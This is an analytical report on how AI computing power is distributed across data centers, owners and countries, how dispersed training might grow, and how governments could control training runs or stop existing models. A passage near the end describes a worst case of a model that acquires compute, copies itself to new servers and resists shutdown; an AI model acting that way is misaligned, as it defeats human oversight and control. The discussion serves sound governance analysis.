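A megawatt at Colossus 2 provides about two and a half times the computing power of one at Huawei's site, so electricity records alone can be misleading. The order of the largest sites is also uncertain. Epoch's ranking of November 6, 2026 puts New Carlisle first and lists Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. SpaceXAI may have switched on more of Colossus 2 since then, but the gap is also within the usual error.

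Colossus 2 has between 3% and 5% of the world's stock, depending on how fast the total has grown since June. The largest site's share is therefore higher than it was in December 2025, and it may keep rising slowly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the total has recently doubled about every nine months.

Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 had only 44% of the world's AI computing power. The rest is in sites that Epoch hasn't found or that are too small for its list, which mainly covers projects planned to reach about 100 MW. At the efficiency of the best US sites, a 100 MW data center would have over 100,000 H100-equivalents, so even a site just below that size could hold thousands of copies of K3.

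### The owners and their tenants

Ownership is much more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Someone who wanted to reach that share would have to deal with only five companies, but well over 86 sites.

The table divides the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch gives figures for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Chinese companies, and the other two rows follow by subtraction.

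| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | its own models, search and advertising, cloud customers |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 7 million | cloud customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | 2.3 million | choosing posts and advertisements, its own models |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | various |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | its own models, and since 2026 other companies' too |
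| Everyone else | 4.1 million | smaller clouds and various other owners |

To divide Nvidia's chips among buyers, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for each customer and Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. The five companies' share may not keep growing. Nvidia said that its other customers led the growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

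The companies best known for their models own little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, almost all of them rented. Adding the model-building divisions of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI brings the total to about 6 million. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. A government could stop a closed model by ordering either the developer or the owner of the chips to shut it down, but for an open-weight model, which anyone can run, it would have to order the chip owners.

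The chips are also concentrated by country. More than 70% of AI computing power is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to the Epoch estimates cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A chip may be in a different country from its owner or user, since American companies also build data centers abroad and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China.

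Estimates for China vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world's total, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk included both and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague started from the amount of work Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million. But the 2.8 million figure assumes that 20% of all chips in China are working at any moment. It would be 5.6 million if the true share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%, so the close match between the two ChinaTalk estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

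### Smaller clouds, single servers and home computers

The 4.1 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" row are more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Their owners include specialised clouds such as CoreWeave and smaller companies that rent out servers by the hour. Renting lets many more people run a large model, but the company that owns the server can still cut them off. Hourly rental prices for GPUs also rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

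Many universities and companies have a single server of eight accelerators. Of the Nvidia chips compared earlier, only B300s have enough memory for one such server to hold K3. Epoch estimates that a B300 costs $38,000 to $49,000, so eight cost about $300,000 to $400,000. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia had sold about 940,000 B300s by October 2025, enough for 117,000 groups of eight. But buyers mostly get Blackwell chips in racks of 72, which cost millions of dollars, so the B300s would be spread across far fewer than 117,000 organisations. Older servers are still useful for other capable models, since even eight H100s can hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits.

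Epoch's totals leave out gaming GPUs, but a rough calculation suggests that their combined memory is large. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $115 billion, about 88% of the company's total, so everything else brought in about $16 billion. If all of that came from 12 GB gaming cards that earned Nvidia $500 each, the company would have sold 31 million cards with a total of 377 million GB, almost a third of the memory in 15.7 million H100s. The real number for that year is lower because the $16 billion includes other products, but the estimate covers only one year of sales.

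Each card holds so little of that memory that one copy of K3 would need 130 such cards, and a model spread over that many homes would take several seconds to produce each token. Home computers matter much more for models like Muse Glimmer, which fits on one high-end gaming GPU. For K3, the relevant home machines are the rare ones with several hundred gigabytes of ordinary memory, like those in the trials described earlier.

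### The shortage of memory chips

Anyone who builds such a machine now competes for memory with the companies that build data centers. Both HBM and ordinary computer memory are made of DRAM chips, so a manufacturer that makes more HBM has less capacity left for PC memory. At Engadget's price of $434 for 32 GB, home users pay about $13.60 per gigabyte for ordinary memory. Epoch estimates that Nvidia pays a similar amount, $10 to $20 per gigabyte, for HBM, which is far faster.

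At Engadget's price, enough ordinary memory to hold K3's weights costs about $21,000. Apple's large-memory computers may have become more expensive too. MindStudio's price for a Mac Studio is $6,000 higher than Geerling's from December 2025, though the two machines may have differed.

The largest buyers have far more to spend than the average customer, and Epoch's ownership estimates assume that they also pay less per chip. The five largest US companies spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI. A long shortage would probably concentrate ownership of large-memory hardware further, because hobbyists and universities would drop out of the market first.

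The shortage of HBM also holds back countries, including China. Epoch AI identifies HBM supply as the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories make more HBM.

### How many copies the hardware could hold

If every H100-equivalent in the December 2025 count had an H100's 80 GB of memory, the total would be enough for about 800,000 copies of K3:

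15.7 million × 80 GB ÷ 1,560 GB ≈ 805,000

The 31 million H100-equivalents of June 2026 could hold 1.6 million copies. These figures are rough upper limits, and the first problem with them is that an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, not memory, which may make the limits too low. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent but has 141 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. The 7 million chips that Nvidia reported shipping outside China by October 2025 had at least 896 million GB in total, assuming 80 GB for each older chip and 192 GB for each Blackwell. That is enough for 574,000 copies, not counting Google's or Amazon's chips.

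Other problems make the real number much lower. H100s in different cities don't form a server, and even in one building, the published set-up for K3 uses 32 H100s instead of the minimum of 20. At 32 per copy, 15.7 million H100s would hold about 490,000 copies. Most accelerators are already in servers or racks, so the work of connecting them is partly done, but their owners would still have to agree to use them this way.

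Most of the chips also have other work to do, though it is unclear how many are idle. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity, which suggests that they are fairly busy. ChinaTalk guesses that utilization is 20% across the whole Chinese fleet, including chips in reserve or not yet installed, which would leave far more to spare. Rental prices have risen, so it is unlikely that a large share of the world's chips is unused and available to anyone.

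But a small share of the total is enough for many copies. If the five largest owners refused to run K3, the remaining 29% of the hardware sold by the end of 2025 would have enough memory for about 300,000 copies. One percent of the June 2026 total could hold 16,000. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Epoch considers smuggling on this scale too small to bring China much closer to the largest US companies in computing power, but 100,000 chips with 80 GB each could hold about 5,000 copies of K3.

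## Forecasts and policy analyses of dispersed computing

A few percent of the world's accelerators could hold tens of thousands of copies of K3. Training a rival to the best models is harder, because a great many accelerators have to work on the same run. In December 2025 Epoch AI forecast how large such a run could become if people pooled their machines over the internet. The argument has four steps:

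1. The largest runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest central runs, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,000 times as much.
2. Since 2020, the computation in dispersed runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year and would close in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.
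3. This growth can only continue if the projects find enough machines. Epoch AI looked at two existing networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin, and concluded that dispersed training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large. With longer runs as well, the computation could grow 50 to 5,000 times.
4. The fast growth could last three to six years, but dispersed runs would not catch up with the frontier this decade.

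### How the forecast has held up

If dispersed runs had kept growing 20-fold a year, the largest would have reached about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by October 2026. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, Orion-100B took far less, and no larger run seems to have followed. Over the same ten months, the largest data center grew from about 300,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.5 million, so the gap between dispersed and centralized computing has probably widened. That is a short period, though, and a single well-funded project could restore the trend.

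Epoch AI's optimism about internet connections has held up better. It calculated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 and, if the training text grew in proportion, 64 times the computation. Covenant-72B was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, and the project compressed its updates more than Epoch AI had assumed. But training used only eight times the computation, because the amount of text was about the same. The project was short of machines, the limit Epoch AI had expected to matter most.

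The first comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it ran at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. In 100 days, a network that fast could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in size to the runs that produced GPT-4 and Llama 3. This assumes every machine works at full speed. Epoch AI assumes 30% of full speed for AI data centers, which would lower the total to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

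Kryś and colleagues also warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI, since training is a very different kind of work. But the 280,000 GPUs that took part averaged only about 8 trillion operations a second each, and a current high-end gaming card is more than ten times as fast. The same number of volunteers could do much more today if they had such cards and the software could divide a large model among them.

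The room for growth this leaves depends on the size of today's networks, and Epoch AI's figure for the largest one looks too high. Epoch AI puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, which would make Folding@home less than three times as large. But Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and if training lasted about 81 days, as estimated earlier, the network averaged only 7 × 10^16 operations a second. By that measure, Folding@home was 35 times as large, close to the lower end of Epoch AI's range. Covenant AI's network was then over 4,000 times slower than the frontier data center in Epoch AI's comparison, rather than 300 times.

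The upper end of the range is based on Bitcoin, whose participants have spent about $30 billion on equipment in the hope of earning coins. The same money would pay for an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Only the budgets are comparable, because Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in dispersed training had raised about $145 million, roughly 1/200 of what Bitcoin's participants have spent on equipment. One of these startups, Prime Intellect, aimed to train models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year, but it trained INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster. Reaching Bitcoin's scale would require far larger rewards than these projects have offered.

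Epoch AI's estimate that the growth could last three to six years doesn't fit its other numbers. At 20-fold a year, an increase of 50 to 5,000 times takes 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years would be right for fourfold growth, the rate at which the gap with frontier runs closes. Correcting this makes the conclusion stronger. Dispersed runs would reach even the upper limit of 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2028, when frontier runs that grew fivefold a year would take about 5 × 10^28. Dispersed runs would then have no new machines to add and would still be a factor of 16 behind, before counting the quality lost by splitting the work among many sites.

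A dispersed run can matter without reaching the frontier. Epoch AI expects such projects to help produce larger open-weight models, though some way behind the frontier, and points out that rules aimed at large data centers wouldn't cover these projects.

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Large companies can spread a training run across many sites much more easily, because they can pay for their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would use 10 gigawatts, more than any US power plant can supply. The run would span 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. One of these plants, in Maryland, generates only 2% of the electricity it could in a year.

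The sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs between them and could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4 took. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites use ordinary data parallelism, without any of the methods that reduce communication. The design works if they can exchange gradients fast enough:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each can take at most 4.8 seconds.
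2. Epoch AI allows about 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange.
3. The network has 4,800 km of optical fibre, which a signal crosses in 24 milliseconds.
4. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link of 6 petabits a second sends it in about 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes about 220.

The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. Each link would carry 54 times as much data as the one DriveNets announced in July 2026, over much longer distances. Epoch AI also mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, which gives some support to the idea of training across distant sites, though at a far smaller scale.

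Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as large as they can and to connect distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Separate sites need more permits and engineering, and more things can fail. But because companies could connect distant sites, a local utility could no longer prevent a training run by refusing to supply ten gigawatts.

A national government would lose much less control. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for frontier training, even by combining several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and laying fibre between sites takes construction work that is hard to hide.

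The outcome could differ if the sites belonged to several countries, because several governments would then have a say over one training run. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines distributed training as a way for Europe to combine its scattered chips and power supplies.

### The case for controlling computing power

Data centers appeal to regulators because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case on four properties of computing power:

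- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with heavy cooling equipment.
- It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and calculate how much work they can do.
- Its supply is concentrated. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces.

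Sastry and colleagues consider a finished model hard to detect and hard to quantify. They therefore want governments to regulate the development of powerful models as well as their use. They estimate that running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and that finding the computers running it would be extremely difficult.

Several laws and proposals use the total FLOP of a training run as a rough measure of how dangerous the model could be. The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties above 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. The table compares their thresholds for outright bans with the training runs discussed above.

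| Run or limit | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Lowest proposed ban | 10^24 |
| Second-lowest proposed ban, and the EU threshold | 10^25 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| The other two proposed bans | 10^27 |
| An AI data center for the price of Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design | 5 × 10^28 |

Covenant-72B is below the compute thresholds of all four bans, although the strictest proposal would require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. A volunteer training run on the scale of Folding@home would exceed the thresholds of two of the bans.

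Fixed thresholds also become less useful as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, it would take between nine months and almost three years before a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model using only as much computation as Covenant-72B. The range is too wide for anyone to predict how long a particular threshold will remain useful. Sastry and colleagues argue, however, that the most capable models will keep needing more computation as long as scaling works, so regulators could still find the developers at the frontier.

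### How far dispersal weakens the case

Kryś and colleagues argue that dispersed training threatens detectability in particular, because there may be no single large site to find. It could also make a run harder to stop. The machines in a fully decentralised network would coordinate among themselves and replace any that drop out, and there would be no operator whom a government could order to shut them down.

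No training network had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, and companies still organised both Covenant-72B and Orion-100B. For training, losing the off switch is therefore still mostly a future problem, though Bittensor participants restarted Covenant AI's subnet after its founder left.

Kryś and colleagues expect computing power to remain important. The new methods reduce communication between chips, but a training run needs as much arithmetic as before. Large companies can also adopt any method that works well for volunteers, and they have more chips to use it on. They therefore think export controls still make a difference.

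In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers how dispersed training, though less efficient, could weaken rules based on cluster size, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 tools for enforcing such rules. Governments and companies can already use cloud providers' records, measurements of power consumption, inspections of data centers and export controls. The tools that need years of research include chips that count their own operations, built-in off switches and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. These are the tools that rival countries would most need to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

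Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries by then, which would make it harder to require this feature. If dispersed training continues to scale, frontier runs could also become harder to detect physically within a decade.

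That warning is reasonable over a decade, but the 2026 results give little reason to expect the change soon. Reinforcement learning could bring it forward because it requires machines to exchange less data. But the evidence from INTELLECT-2 is weaker than it appears in Prime Intellect's report. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to perform worse than its base model, though they are unsure whether dispersed training was the cause.

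### Stopping a model that already exists

Most of this analysis is about training. Barnett sharply distinguishes training a model from running one, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A government that wanted to stop people from using a finished model would have four main points of control, all of which change if the weights are released.

| Point of control | Closed model | Released open-weight model |
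|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | The developer can end access for everyone, unless someone has stolen a copy | Release gives this up for good |
| Chip supply | Limits how many people the developer can serve and how soon it can train a successor | Limits future capacity, but existing copies keep running |
| A site's power and network | Stops the model if the government reaches every site that runs it | Stops only the copies at that site |
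| Orders to hosts | Work even if the developer refuses to cooperate | Reach rented servers, but not machines that users own |

Custody of the weights is the strongest control over a closed model, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer that deleted a model could not prove to another government that every copy was gone.

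A developer loses control of a released model's weights once others download them. K3's 1.56 TB takes about seven hours to download at 500 Mbps. Moonshot could remove the files from its own page the next day, but people who already had them could pass them on. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to contain weights that a developer had shared with only a few partners, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had made further copies.

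Controls on chip supply work slowly because they don't affect chips already in use. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips, which come from a few factories, than to find chips already sold. The world's stock doubles about every nine months, so a year without new chips would leave it at about 40% of the size it would otherwise have reached. That would badly hurt a company with a growing closed service but hardly affect someone who already had the hardware for one copy of K3. Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to leave consumer hardware out of such controls as far as possible, so the home computers that have run K3 would mostly be exempt.

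Cutting off a site's power stops everything there, including the work of unrelated customers. A government can identify the large sites that run a closed model for millions of users, with the developer's help if necessary. A private copy is much harder to notice. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 32 H100s in a published set-up for K3 would draw about 41 kilowatts, about as much as 30 households. Cutting the internet connection would immediately stop a model split across distant machines. It would also cut off remote users of a copy kept at one site, but the owner could still use that copy on the premises.

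Orders to hosts are more precise. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, which Sastry and colleagues compare to shutting down the servers of an illegal online drug market. But the host first has to know which customer is running the model, and finding a data center doesn't reveal what its machines are doing. According to Ansari, customers can also move to providers in countries with fewer rules, and such orders don't reach machines on a user's own premises.

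A service that offered K3 to millions would need large hosts and would be fairly easy to stop, unlike a single copy on its owner's hardware. Which case matters more depends partly on how much computation future models need to do their best work. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if developers improve models mainly by giving them more computing power during use, released weights will become somewhat less important. Someone with one slow copy would get much less out of the model than a company with a data center. The same shift could reduce the need for power-intensive data centers, which would make the hardware easier to disperse.

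Barnett's worst case is a model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these measures might fail. He advises preventing the training of dangerous models, since stopping them afterwards could require monitoring every small cluster able to run one.

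### Oversight and concentrated power

A company that hosts a model can notice when a customer is using it to prepare an attack and cut the customer off. Nobody supervises a private copy this way, and the developer can't force its owner to install a correction. These losses matter even if most people who run private copies only want privacy or independence.

Tools that preserve oversight could also do harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing power could help governments suppress dissent and large companies protect themselves from competitors. Monitoring could expose people's private information and companies' secrets. Ansari adds that remote off switches in chips would give chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else. Foreign customers could then lose the use of hardware they had bought, not just access to a service.

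The conflict is clearest in Barnett's recommendation that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centers instead. This would make the chips easier to track, but a university that now owns a server would depend on a cloud company's permission. It would also strengthen the companies that already own most of the hardware.

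Toth and Oprisa instead want networks of smaller participants to train capable models on consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues see some value in this, because cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Dispersed training could also use private data, such as recordings from cars, without the owners handing it over. If dispersed models stay well behind the frontier and defenders have time to prepare, Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene.

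Released weights already offer some of this protection. A hospital with its own copy of K3 can keep using it whatever a foreign government or Moonshot decides. But the hospital can't train a successor, so it depends on a large developer to release the next model. If developers stopped releasing their best models, the hospital's copy would fall further behind each year. Any dangerous ability in the released weights would still be available to everyone who had them.

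One proposed compromise is to divide authority over large data centers. A big training run could start only if several parties approved it, such as governments and independent auditors, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No government could then misuse the system alone. Sastry and colleagues caution that every party with a veto could also block useful work. Ansari considers the idea speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype.
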